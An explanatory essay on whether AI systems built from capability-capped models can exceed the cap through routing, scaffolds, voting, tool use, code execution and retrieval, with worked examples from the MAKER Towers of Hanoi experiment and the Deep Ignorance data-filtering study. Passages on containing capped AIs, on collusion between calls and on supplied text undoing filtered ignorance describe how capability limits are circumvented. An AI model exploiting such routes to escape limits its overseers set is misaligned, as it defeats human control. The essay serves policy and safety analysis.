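# Can AI systems built from capability-capped models exceed the cap?

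## What does it mean for an AI system to exceed the capability of its parts?

A *capability ceiling*, or cap, is a rule that AI may not exceed a stated level of ability, here roughly that of human experts. Proponents want to hold AI at that level for some years while researchers work on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Most proposals set the level for a single AI, but companies seldom run a model by itself. They run it inside software that supplies instructions, searches the web, executes code and stores notes, and they often run many copies at once. The assembled system may be able to do things that none of its models can do alone, so it could exceed the cap even if each of its models does not.

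### Why hold AI near human level

The best-known statement of the idea is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a research team with a four-year deadline and a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. Developers align current models largely by having people judge the models' answers and training the models toward the answers people prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad, which they could not reliably do for a system much smarter than themselves. OpenAI therefore aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing to scale up its work. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said in AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, that they would train the researcher first and then ask it how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human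 ability. OpenAI treated human level as an intermediate step and proposed no rule against going past it. "Roughly human-level" described the model itself, since the plan was to develop a training method and "validate the resulting model", and OpenAI set no limit on how much computing power could be used to run that model.

The broader notion is *capability restraint*, which Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, defines as the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. In his simplified picture, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI systems it has built or deployed, and a safety range, the most powerful ones it could build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith's measure of power includes both what the AIs can do and the "affordances" people give them, such as access and tools.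 A company that grants an unchanged model new permissions has therefore moved its frontier. Carlsmith's limit thus applies to systems, though he does not set it at human level.

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), expects AIs to do much of the alignment research during a delay, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but even AIs would need time. He also weighs the harm of delay, since safe superintelligence might remove other dangers and every year of waiting prolongs them. He puts the yearly risk of death for an average person at 0.75% and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. On those figures, delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, which he thinks is quite easy for some years but perhaps not for decades. The difficulty of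 enforcement further limits how long a delay is useful. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith prefers a series of stages, each with standards to meet before the next, to a single long pause.

Plan A, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes a literal ceiling on AI capabilities. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing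 Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes a "moving capabilities ceiling" that both countries raise at the same rate, followed by a pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human geniuses.

There are two reasons to stop at the level of top humans. AIs at that level would still resemble current ones, so current alignment methods might more or less work on them. And if those methods fail, guards, monitoring and slow network links could keep them inside their data centres, though nobody expects these measures to contain a superintelligence.

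Plan A caps the capability of the trained AIs but not their number. Astral Codex Ten describes millions to billions of them, and tens of billions of researcher-years for alignment. A treaty proposal from the previous year, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would instead postpone superintelligence itself until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. That aim does not specify whether superintelligence means one very capable model or a large system of less capable ones.

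Plan A relies on enormous numbers of AIs for its benefits, but its safety case assumes that the guards face opponents of no more than top-human ability. If many AIs together are more capable than any one of them, that assumption needs a separate defence.

### The parts of a coding agent

An ordinary coding agent, such as one that fixes bugs in a large program, has all the parts that matter. At its centre is a *model*, a single neural network with fixed weights, the numbers learned in training. The model takes an input and returns text. By itself, it cannot open a file or run a program, and nothing carries over from one call to the next.

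The *scaffold*, also called a harness, is the software around the model. It sends the model the programmer's request, standing instructions and a list of available actions. The model returns, say, a command to search the files for an error message. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, perhaps two hundred times, until the program passes its tests or the budget runs out. The file search, the code interpreter and the test program are *tools*, external programs that the model can use through the scaffold. A *component* is any model or tool that a larger system calls. A *composite system* is the models, tools and scaffold considered as a single performer of tasks.

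A *deployed system* is a composite system as it actually runs, with its permissions, number of copies and computing budget. One firm may let the agent change only a practice copy of its website; another may run five hundred copies with access to the live one. Both have the same composite system, and the second has deployed something much more powerful. (Statutes draw the line between model and system in their own ways.)

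A system's *capability profile* is its level on each of many skills, and the profile is *jagged* when the levels differ widely. A coding model may write a correct sorting routine on the first attempt and then miscount the files in a folder. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes the same unevenness in AI models generally, with doctoral-level reasoning on some hard problems and embarrassing mistakes on easier ones. Scaffolds can add to this unevenness, because a scaffold built for one field brings in that field's knowledge and habits of reasoning, sometimes at the expense of other tasks. Agents that share a model can therefore have different specialties. A larger system can exploit such differences by choosing which model or agent to use for each task, but it would gain nothing from choosing if they all had the same strengths and weaknesses.

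### Breadth, length, depth and volume

A composite system exceeds its components in *breadth* when it covers more skills than any one of them. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. An orchestrator agent has one agent search for market news and company filings, another extract the revenue and income figures, and a third run code to analyse the trend, then combines their results into a summary. No agent in the group could have produced the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues suspect that general intelligence may first appear in a network of this kind, which they call patchwork AGI.

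*Length* means finishing longer tasks. A single model call produces one output and can take in only a limited amount of text. Stored notes and repeated tests let the coding agent carry a repair through hundreds of calls, though no single step is harder.

*Depth* means solving harder problems than any component can. It is easy to confuse with length, because many problems that look deep are actually long. A proof may be difficult because it has a thousand routine steps that must be kept in order, or because it depends on one idea that none of the components ever produces. A system gains length by keeping the steps in order and depth by supplying the missing idea. Both are impressive, but they need different explanations.

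With *volume*, the system does more work per day, but the quality of the work stays the same. If a coding agent repairs ten faults a day, five hundred copies will repair five thousand, provided there are that many faults and the copies don't interfere with one another. Plan A is mostly about volume. Astral Codex Ten reports that it predicts double-digit and even triple-digit yearly economic growth from AIs that individually do not surpass the best humans.

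Running more copies of a model can also let a system solve harder problems. If five hundred copies try the same hard problem and a test program picks out the one correct answer, the system has solved a problem that a single copy would nearly always fail. A rule that ignores the number of copies because it doesn't change each copy's ability will miss such cases.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a related classification with three forms, but he compared systems with humans and human organisations instead of with their own components. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively.

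Speed corresponds mainly to volume. It also shortens the time a long task takes, but it does not add length, because a worker who loses track of a task after a hundred steps will just lose track sooner at double speed. Collective superintelligence covers breadth and volume, and also length when the work can be divided into pieces that separate workers can finish and check. Quality corresponds to depth. The match is loose because superintelligence is measured against humans, while these four dimensions compare a system with its own parts. A team of weak models may exceed each of its members in all four ways and still fall far short of one competent human. When every component is under a cap, a system must exceed its parts to break the cap, but it can exceed them by a great deal without coming near the cap.

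Bostrom also argued that any of the three forms could, given time, develop the technology to create the other two. If he was right, a ceiling on quality alone would last only until fast or numerous human-level AIs found a way past it, unless the rule also governed what they work on.

### A router that breaks an average cap

How easily a composite system can exceed a capability cap depends on how the cap combines different skills into one score. Suppose human experts score 100 on each of three skills, and a regulator forbids any AI whose average exceeds 80. A developer has three models with uneven skills and adds a router, a small program that sends each task to the model best at it.

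| | Programming | Chemistry | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Model A | 95 | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| Model B | 60 | 95 | 65 | 73.3 |
| Model C | 70 | 60 | 95 | 75 |
| Router over A, B and C | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Each model is within the cap, but the router averages 95, far above it, without any change to the models. Two models are enough to exceed the cap, since a router over A and B scores 95, 95 and 70, an average of 86.7.

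The router doesn't have to be very good either, as long as it can usually tell a chemistry question from a legal one. Suppose it picks the right model with probability *p* and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. A wrong choice yields about 64.2 points on average, so the system's expected score is 95*p* + 64.2(1 − *p*), which passes 80 once *p* exceeds roughly 0.51. Choosing at random among the three models is right a third of the time and scores 74.4 on average, which is within the cap.

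With perfect routing, a system's score on each skill is the highest score that any of its models has on that skill. The average of these highest scores is never lower than the best single model's average, and it is higher unless one model is best, or tied for best, at every skill. A system can therefore exceed a cap on its models' average scores when the models are strongest at different skills.

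A cap of 100 on each skill has no such gap. If no model scores above 100 in chemistry, programming or law, a system that routes each question to the best model for that skill cannot score above 100 in any of them, because routing only selects among existing answers. But a method that improves the answers themselves, such as checking many attempts with a test program, can lift a system above all its models on a single skill.

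Under the stricter rule, a regulator could keep every routed system's average at or below 80 by setting the limit at 80 on each skill, but all three models would then fail, each because of its one score of 95. When models are jagged, the regulator has to choose between a per-skill limit low enough to forbid useful specialists and one high enough to permit a system that is nearly expert at everything. The row of 100s also combines a programmer, a chemist and a lawyer, rather than describing one person. The routed system scores below each of them in their own field but would probably beat any one of them across all three, so whether it reaches "human expert level" depends on whether it is compared with one person across all the fields or with a specialist in each.

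### The choice of baseline

Whether a system exceeds its parts also depends on which parts the comparison uses. Suppose that a bare model, given only the text of a program, repairs 20 faults out of 100. The same model with file search and a test program repairs 55, and a team of three such agents repairs 60. The team repairs three times as many faults as the bare model but only five more than a single model with tools, so most of the gain comes from the search and the tests. Both comparisons are correct, but a developer selling a team of agents has an incentive to report only the first.

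The best component can be an even stricter baseline, because some tools are already superhuman. A language model connected to a chess engine plays better than any human, but so does the engine alone. The combined system is far better at chess than the model but no better than the engine, which supplies the skill. A per-skill cap that counts tools as components would therefore forbid chess engines and pocket calculators, while one that doesn't would let a general-purpose model gain superhuman skill from any tool it can access. Carlsmith warns against treating AI capability as one-dimensional, partly because narrow systems may deliver many benefits without the dangers of general agents. A regulator who exempts narrow systems for that reason still has to consider which other systems can use them.

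"Best component" can mean either the best model for each task or the best single model overall. In the routing example, the system never beats the best model for the task at hand, but it beats every single model overall. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a group has collective capability when it routinely succeeds at tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. A router adds nothing by that test when each task needs only one skill, but it can help with jobs that mix skills. Suppose a job needs one step each of programming, chemistry and law, and the scores are independent percentage chances of success. Models A and C would each complete the job about 40% of the time and model B about 37%. The routed system would complete it about 86% of the time without exceeding 95 on any skill.

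## How can unreliable models finish tasks far longer than any of them can manage alone?

If each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the whole task, then a task of *s* steps succeeds with probability *p*ˢ. The chances multiplied in the same way in the routed system's three-step job. With *p* = 0.99, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. A model that makes one mistake in a thousand steps would score very well on most tests, but it would almost never get through 10,000 steps in a row.

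A model working alone may do even worse than this formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, reports that reliability falls faster with length than it would if errors were independent. This suggests that steps are harder in longer tasks, probably because the model has to read more and more of its own earlier output. The paper concludes that errors are correlated across steps, but correlation alone would make reliability fall more slowly, because mistakes that cluster in a few bad runs leave more runs without any.

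The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is an easy way to measure how models handle longer tasks. A player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Researchers at Apple gave the puzzle to leading reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The models solved small versions, then failed abruptly as disks were added. The technology company Cognizant (2025) puts the point of complete failure at about eight disks, or 255 moves, and notes that the models still had room to write more.

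### One move per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, the system that the laboratory built. Its scaffold splits the puzzle so that each model call makes a single move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which the scaffold passes to the next call. The input doesn't include the history of the game, so it doesn't grow as the game goes on.

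The scaffold requests each move several times and counts identical replies as votes. It stops when one reply is *k* votes ahead of every other, a rule that Meyerson and colleagues call first-to-ahead-by-*k*. With *k* = 3, three identical replies in a row settle the move. If one of the first three differs, sampling continues until one reply leads by three.

The scaffold doesn't count a reply as a vote if it exceeds a length limit or breaks the required format. It discards the reply and makes a new call, even where it could have worked out the intended answer. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a model that makes an early mistake often goes on to contradict itself at length. In one such reply, the model misread which disks were free to move, found three legal moves where the strategy allows only one, and reasoned in circles until it hit the limit of 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that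 models read and write).

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) compares this design with the error-correcting codes that engineers use to send data over noisy lines. Both fix errors locally, before they can spread. The comparison is loose, as the paper acknowledges, because its theory concerns checks that never certify a wrong answer, while a vote can certify one.

### The arithmetic of voting

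Suppose that all the wrong replies to a step agree with one another, which is the worst case for the vote. Take any race that the correct answer wins by *k* votes, and turn every correct vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a correct one. The wrong answer now wins by *k*. The original race has exactly *k* more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. Every race has such a mirror image, so these are also the odds that the correct answer wins the step. The chance of getting all *s* steps right is therefore

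(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With *k* = 1 the formula reduces to *p*ˢ. For a million steps and *p* = 0.99, it gives the following values.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of error per step | Chance of a perfect run | Expected model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 2.0 million |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 0.36 | 3.1 million |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.99 | 4.1 million |

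Using four times as many model calls raises the chance of finishing the task from almost zero to almost one. Requiring a lead of one more vote multiplies the number of steps the system can finish at a given reliability by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 99 here, so *k* = 5 is enough for about 100 million steps. The required *k* therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, ln *s*, and the total number of calls grows with *s* ln *s*. The votes on each step can run at the same time, so the time taken grows only with *s*.

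Voting is affordable only because each call does so little. If a call handles *m* steps, the probability that it gets them all right is *p*ᵐ. As *m* grows, votes for the correct answer become rare, and the cost of the whole task rises in proportion to 1/*p*ᵐ⁻¹. With *p* = 0.99 and the same *k*, the task is 2.7 times as expensive with calls of 100 steps, and about 23,000 times as expensive with calls of 1,000 steps. In theory the vote would still settle on the right answer, but the cost would be prohibitive.

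### A million moves without an error

For the full experiment, Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. They first tested several models on random samples of single moves. Relatively small models without extended reasoning made about as few errors as more advanced reasoning models, and error rates stayed stable as the number of disks grew. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that gets roughly one move in a thousand wrong, and set *k* = 3. At an error rate of exactly one in a thousand, the formula gives a 35% chance of a perfect run with *k* = 2 and 99.9% with *k* = 3.

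The formula assumes that errors in repeated calls are independent. To check this, the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move had an error in both runs. This is what we would expect if errors were independent, since two runs with about ten errors each would almost never share one. But the check could easily have missed a rare kind of move that the model usually gets wrong. If the whole puzzle contained ten such moves, a random sample of 10,000 would include none of them about nine times out of ten.

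The full run was a much stronger test, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It needed at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. After the third round of voting, the number of undecided moves shrank exponentially, as the theory predicts.

However, errors were not fully independent. If every move had the same error rate, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The researchers found many more such moves when they accepted overlong replies and repaired misformatted ones. Discarding these replies removed some of the double errors but hardly changed the average error rate.

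The vote on move 10,241 was much closer than the perfect record suggests. It took 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the model sometimes read one list from the wrong end. In those replies, it took disk 14 to be on top of a peg where disk 2 was, and illegally moved disk 13 onto that peg. These replies agreed on the move but wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the scaffold counted them as two candidates. The correct reply led each of them by three after 18 votes, so between eight and ten of the votes must have been wrong. If the scaffold had compared only the moves, the correct move would not yet have led by three and might have been behind. Extra samples later confirmed that the correct reply's lead over each rival kept growing.

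### Execution and insight

The experiment shows that a system of models can finish a longer task than any of them can alone, but not that it can do harder reasoning. Every prompt included the strategy: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it; otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves it in place. Anyone can follow those two rules without understanding the puzzle. The researchers also decided in advance what counted as a step. A short conventional program can solve the whole puzzle without a language model.

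Meyerson and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish *insight*, which produces ideas and plans, from *execution*, which carries them out, and they set out to study execution. Supplying the strategy let them separate failures to follow a plan from failures to find one. They add that models most often suggest this same strategy when they aren't given one. As for the short program, they reply that they wanted to know how many steps a system of language models can sustain, and the puzzle is only a convenient way to find out.

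They also defend the zero-error target against the objection that most real projects survive a few mistakes, so the test is too harsh. They argue that it exposes rare faults that a looser target would hide, and that some safety-critical work allows no errors. They leave open whether some important problems can't be broken into such small steps, or would take too much computing to break down.

A regulator might limit models by the longest task they finish reliably. Although the strategy was supplied, the result shows that such a limit would do little to restrict a system built from those models when the work divides as cleanly as this puzzle. Without voting, and at one error per thousand moves, gpt-4.1-mini has an even chance of getting through about 700 moves, but the system built from it made 1,500 times as many.

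Meyerson and colleagues regard the design as safer than building ever more capable models. They argue that each call receives little information and can affect little, that small models can do most of the work, and that collusion between separate calls would be difficult. If they are right, a cap on components would preserve many of the benefits of more powerful AI. The argument is stronger for a model with harmful aims of its own than for a person who gives the system a harmful plan. In this work the researchers supplied the plan, and a model given one step in a million is unlikely to recognise what the steps add up to.

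### When the most common answer is wrong

Voting selects the answer a model gives most often, so it helps only where that answer is correct. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, the correct answer wins 23% of the time with *k* = 3 and less than 2% with *k* = 10. When there are several different wrong answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes, as long as no wrong answer is more common.

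*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a general version for a simple vote with a fixed number of samples. If the correct answer leads every wrong one by at least a margin γ, the number of votes needed per step grows with the logarithm of the chain's length and with 1/γ². Halving the margin quadruples the votes needed, and the guarantee does not hold if there is no margin.

A few bad steps can ruin a long task. Take the million steps with *p* = 0.99 again, and suppose that on ten of them the correct answer has only a 40% chance against a single wrong answer. The average success rate is still 0.99 to four decimal places. With *k* = 4, all the ordinary steps succeed in 99% of attempts, but all ten bad steps succeed in only about one attempt in 67 million. A larger *k* lowers that chance further, and a smaller one makes the ordinary steps more likely to fail, so no value of *k* works. If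 the correct answer had a 60% chance on those ten steps, the whole task would succeed 99.7% of the time with *k* = 20, using about five times as much compute as *k* = 4.

These bad steps are an extreme case of *correlated errors*, mistakes that several calls make on the same items. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) treats milder correlation as a reduction in the number of independent votes. If the average correlation between two votes' errors is ρ, *N* votes are worth only *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and no number of votes is worth more than about 3.3.

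This figure measures how closely the votes agree, not whether they agree on the right answer. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if a shared cause makes some items harder but the correct answer still wins on each, correlation only slows the vote's convergence on the correct answers, but if the cause pushes the chance of a correct vote below half on some items, a fixed share of errors remains no matter how many votes are added.

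*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a formula for that remaining error in a model where one hidden factor sways every voter. If each voter is right 80% of the time and the hidden correlation is 0.3, a majority vote among infinitely many voters would still be wrong about 6% of the time, and a chain of 11 such decisions would fail more often than not.

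Whether models' errors are independent enough in practice depends on the questions. Voting over repeated samples raised accuracy by 17.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes the gain to samples going wrong at different points in their reasoning. On harder problems, voting can lower accuracy. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting over five samples cut the score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 70.0% to 56.7%, because the model was right less than half the time on many of the problems. The drop is only four problems out of 30, so chance may explain part of it.

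Extended reasoning may make the votes less independent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks from models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. Gpt-4.1-mini's lack of a reasoning mode may therefore have been an advantage for MAKER, in addition to its price. Althoubi also tested weighting the votes by the model's confidence, and none of the 280 combinations of method, data set and model beat a plain majority. Mixing models may not solve the problem either, since *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that fail the same question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

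### Attempts on less tidy tasks

A web page offers many reasonable actions and no fixed list of steps. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues tested voting on every step of web tasks in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. On WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks of about 8 to 12 steps, success rose from 38.8% with one sample per step to 43.2% with ten, but was 43.0% with twenty. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real websites and averages 17 steps per task, success fell from 22.6% with one sample to 15.1% with twenty. Lee and colleagues suspect that votes for the same action were split among different wordings, even though they used another model to group equivalent actions before counting the votes.

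Split votes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A vote among ten samples removed few of the errors on WebArena-Lite, so most of the failures must come from steps where the model usually picks the wrong action, or from tasks that it cannot do at all. If the failures were independent slips, a success rate of 38.8% over ten steps would mean that each step succeeds about 91% of the time, and the vote would have removed nearly all of the errors.

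Lee and colleagues did better with an *arbiter*, another call to the same model that chooses among the proposed actions. The arbiter sometimes overruled a nearly unanimous and correct vote, so they used it only when the votes were divided. This raised the success rate to 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web, about nine percentage points above a single sample on each benchmark. Those are the best results from several settings, and the average on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%. The gains are useful but far smaller than the increase from a few hundred moves to a million.

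*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) makes a far larger claim, reporting a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability across three business uses. Its system splits a job into small actions, gives each action to several different models and takes the most common answer. However, its proof assumes that the models' outputs are independent. The figure also seems to come from the formula rather than from observed failures, since dividing the assumed error rate of 5% by the target of 3.4 errors per million gives about 14,700.

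Splitting up a task can also help without a vote. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports that a system of five main agents with narrow roles got a perfect score on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The system's three main mechanisms are decomposing tasks, verifying execution and recovering from errors. The designers built each mechanism to handle a category of failure they had identified, so the score may be weaker evidence of how the system would do on other kinds of phone tasks.

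The puzzle also obscures a drawback of splitting work, because the next call needs only the positions of 20 disks and the previous move. In a software repair, the next agent may need to know why its predecessor rejected an earlier fix, so the predecessor has to write that down. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) includes this drawback in a mathematical model of a chain of steps. Each agent that hands over must write a summary, which leaves it fewer tokens for thinking. A handover after every step, as in MAKER, maximizes the tokens used on summaries. Experiments in *When to Use Subagents* (2026) similarly suggest that delegation tends to help when the parts of a task have few links between them, while a single agent often does better on tightly connected work.

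Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to have the model find the steps itself. In a more general version of MAKER, some calls propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others vote on the proposals. The system splits each simpler problem the same way, down to a fixed depth. Further calls then solve the smallest problems and combine the answers, again with votes. With gpt-4.1-mini in every role and a large enough *k*, the system solved all the test multiplications of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Such multiplications are hard for language models, but schools teach how to break them into smaller ones. The model therefore had to apply a familiar decomposition, which is much easier than finding one for a problem that nobody has yet broken down.

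## What do tools, code execution and retrieval add to a capped model?

The system that Meyerson and colleagues built divided six-digit multiplications into small pieces, voted on every piece and still got about one in twenty wrong. A model that can run code gets them all right with one line of Python. It only has to recognise that the problem is a multiplication, because the computer does the arithmetic. Specialist programs, retrieved documents and external memory can extend a model similarly. In each case the model supplies only part of the skill, so a cap on the model restricts only that part.

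### Specialist tools

General-purpose language models still play chess worse than strong humans, though they are improving quickly. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) tested more than 50 models, and most could not reliably beat an opponent that played random moves. The highest estimated Elo rating was about 758, for OpenAI's o3 on a low reasoning setting. The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Ten months later, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, on a different scale where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. On those figures, Gemini would score between four and five points in 100 games against that grandmaster.

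According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, chess engines such as Stockfish have been superhuman for many years and would beat every leading language model. A developer can give a model access to an engine by adding a command to the scaffold that takes a position and returns a move. The model writes the position in standard notation, sends it to the engine and copies out the reply. The model then plays superhuman chess, although the engine chooses the moves.

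A model still needs some competence to do clerical work. In the tests by Kolasani and colleagues, models without extended reasoning lost 72% of their games because they failed to produce a valid command or move within the allowed attempts. A model that often fails this way would gain little from an engine.

Google's 2025 chess tournament for language models barred third-party tools so that the models could not get moves from the chess engine Stockfish (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The rule is sensible for comparing models, but a regulator who relied on such a test would record a model as weaker than a grandmaster, even though the same model could beat the world champion when deployed with an engine.

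Bhaskar and colleagues combined the two kinds of program more closely. They connected SmolLM3, a small language model with little or no chess training, to Leela, a nearly superhuman chess network. The language model reads the numbers that pass between Leela's layers, not just the move that Leela would choose. After seven rounds of further training, in which Stockfish helped filter out bad moves, the combined model reached a rating of 2697, about the level of the median grandmaster. It also explains its moves in words, though less accurately than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

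An early version of the model had a rating of 1782. A version without the chess network Leela was rated 514, as was a version that had Leela but had not been trained to read its signals. Bhaskar and colleagues give the same rating to a model that lost all 32 of its games. The language model therefore needed both Leela and the training to interpret it. In positions with several good moves, the finished model disagreed with Leela 54% of the time, so it does more than copy Leela's choices.

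Few scientific tools do a whole job on their own, as a chess engine does. In the Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, language-model agents had to combine several tools to design *nanobodies*, small antibody fragments, that would bind to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) describes how a human researcher gave the problem to a "principal investigator" agent, which created specialist agents in immunology, computational biology and machine learning. Another agent acted as critic. All the agents met to discuss the plan, and then single agents carried out specific tasks.

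The agents preferred nanobodies to full-sized antibodies because software can model smaller proteins more reliably. They started from four known nanobodies and built a pipeline from three existing programs (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026, *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*). ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, first estimated which mutations were plausible. AlphaFold-Multimer then predicted how each candidate would fit against the viral protein, and Rosetta estimated how stable the combination would be. Finally, a weighted score ranked the candidates.

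The pipeline produced 92 designs within a few days. In the laboratory, bacteria made more than 90% of them in soluble form, and two gained the ability to bind to recent variants. Kim and colleagues caution that binding is an early step and that researchers still have to test whether the nanobodies neutralise the virus and are safe. Two successes in 92 are also hard to judge without knowing how a human team would have done with the same three programs.

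The Virtual Lab exceeded the cap in breadth. The language model could not have predicted protein structures to this standard by itself, and none of the three programs could have chosen nanobodies or designed the pipeline. Organisation also mattered. Kim and colleagues report that groups of agents without specialist roles repeated each other's arguments and often failed to settle on a strategy.

People wrote only about 1% of the project's text, but they also chose the problem, ran the experiments and, according to Stanford University, added tools when the agents asked for them. An agent that can request tools may have different capabilities at the end of a project than at the start, even though its model has not changed.

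### Code execution

A code interpreter runs whatever program the model writes, exactly and very fast, but it has no expertise in subjects such as chess or proteins. It removes arithmetic slips and lets the model replace a derivation with a simulation. For example, a model that could not derive the formula for first-to-ahead-by-*k* voting could write a short program that runs the contest a million times and counts the wins.

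The model can also save a program it has written and use it later as a tool, and the tool may do its job better than the model could. People have written programs that outperform them for decades. Deep Blue, the first chess program to defeat a world champion, used search and hand-written rules for evaluating positions, and its programmers could not have beaten Garry Kasparov themselves. A language model that knows how chess programs work could write one that plays better than it does, given enough time and computing. A capped model that is denied existing superhuman tools may therefore still be able to build its own.

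How much code helps depends on the problem. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2 a Python session from which it could also make further model calls. They tested it on LongCoT-Mini, a set of problems with many interdependent parts. Its score rose from 36.6% to 93.0% in chess and from 53.6% to 86.7% in logic, perhaps because both have exact rules that a program can follow. But the score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. These scores do not separate the effect of running code from that of the extra calls.

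When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to break the problems down, the system beat the bare model in every field, with 32.0% in mathematics and 46.0% in computer science. People wrote the hints, as they had the strategy in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. So the same scaffold can raise or lower a model's score, depending on whether the model can use it effectively, and a regulator who tries only one configuration may badly underestimate what the system can do.

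### Retrieval

Retrieval adds text to the model's input at run time, for example by searching the web or a private database. The model can use facts from the retrieved documents, but it relies on its own ability to read them and apply them to the question.

This matters when a developer tries to keep a model weak in a dangerous field by removing that field from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* on dual-use biology, meaning knowledge with both beneficial and harmful applications. They filtered out the relevant documents and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. On questions about the filtered topics, these models did much worse than one trained on the unfiltered data, and in one test format they did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects did not suffer. The ignorance largely persisted after further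 training on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text.

The researchers then had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They tested the models on these questions with the abstract ("open book") and without it ("closed book"). The filtered models did well on the open-book questions, as did the unfiltered model. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand a text, so supplying a paragraph was enough to undo the cap on the question it covered.

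The open-book test is easy. Each abstract contained the answer, and the instructions for writing the questions required them to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. A research project would also involve finding the right documents, reconciling many of them and doing practical work that papers describe incompletely. The experiment therefore shows that supplied text can replace missing facts, but not that a filtered model with a search engine equals an expert.

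O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes a forbidden topic, prevented the filtered models from using the supplied text. However, none of the defences they tried withstood further training and supplied text together. They point out that a filtered model's ability to use supplied text can even be useful to a company that runs its own model, which could keep the model ignorant by default and connect a sensitive database only for users it trusts. A company that publishes the model's weights has no such control, because whoever downloads them decides what the model reads.

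### External memory

A model can take in only a fixed amount of text per call, called its *context window*. But if it can read and write to an external store, the context window does not, in principle, limit what it can compute.

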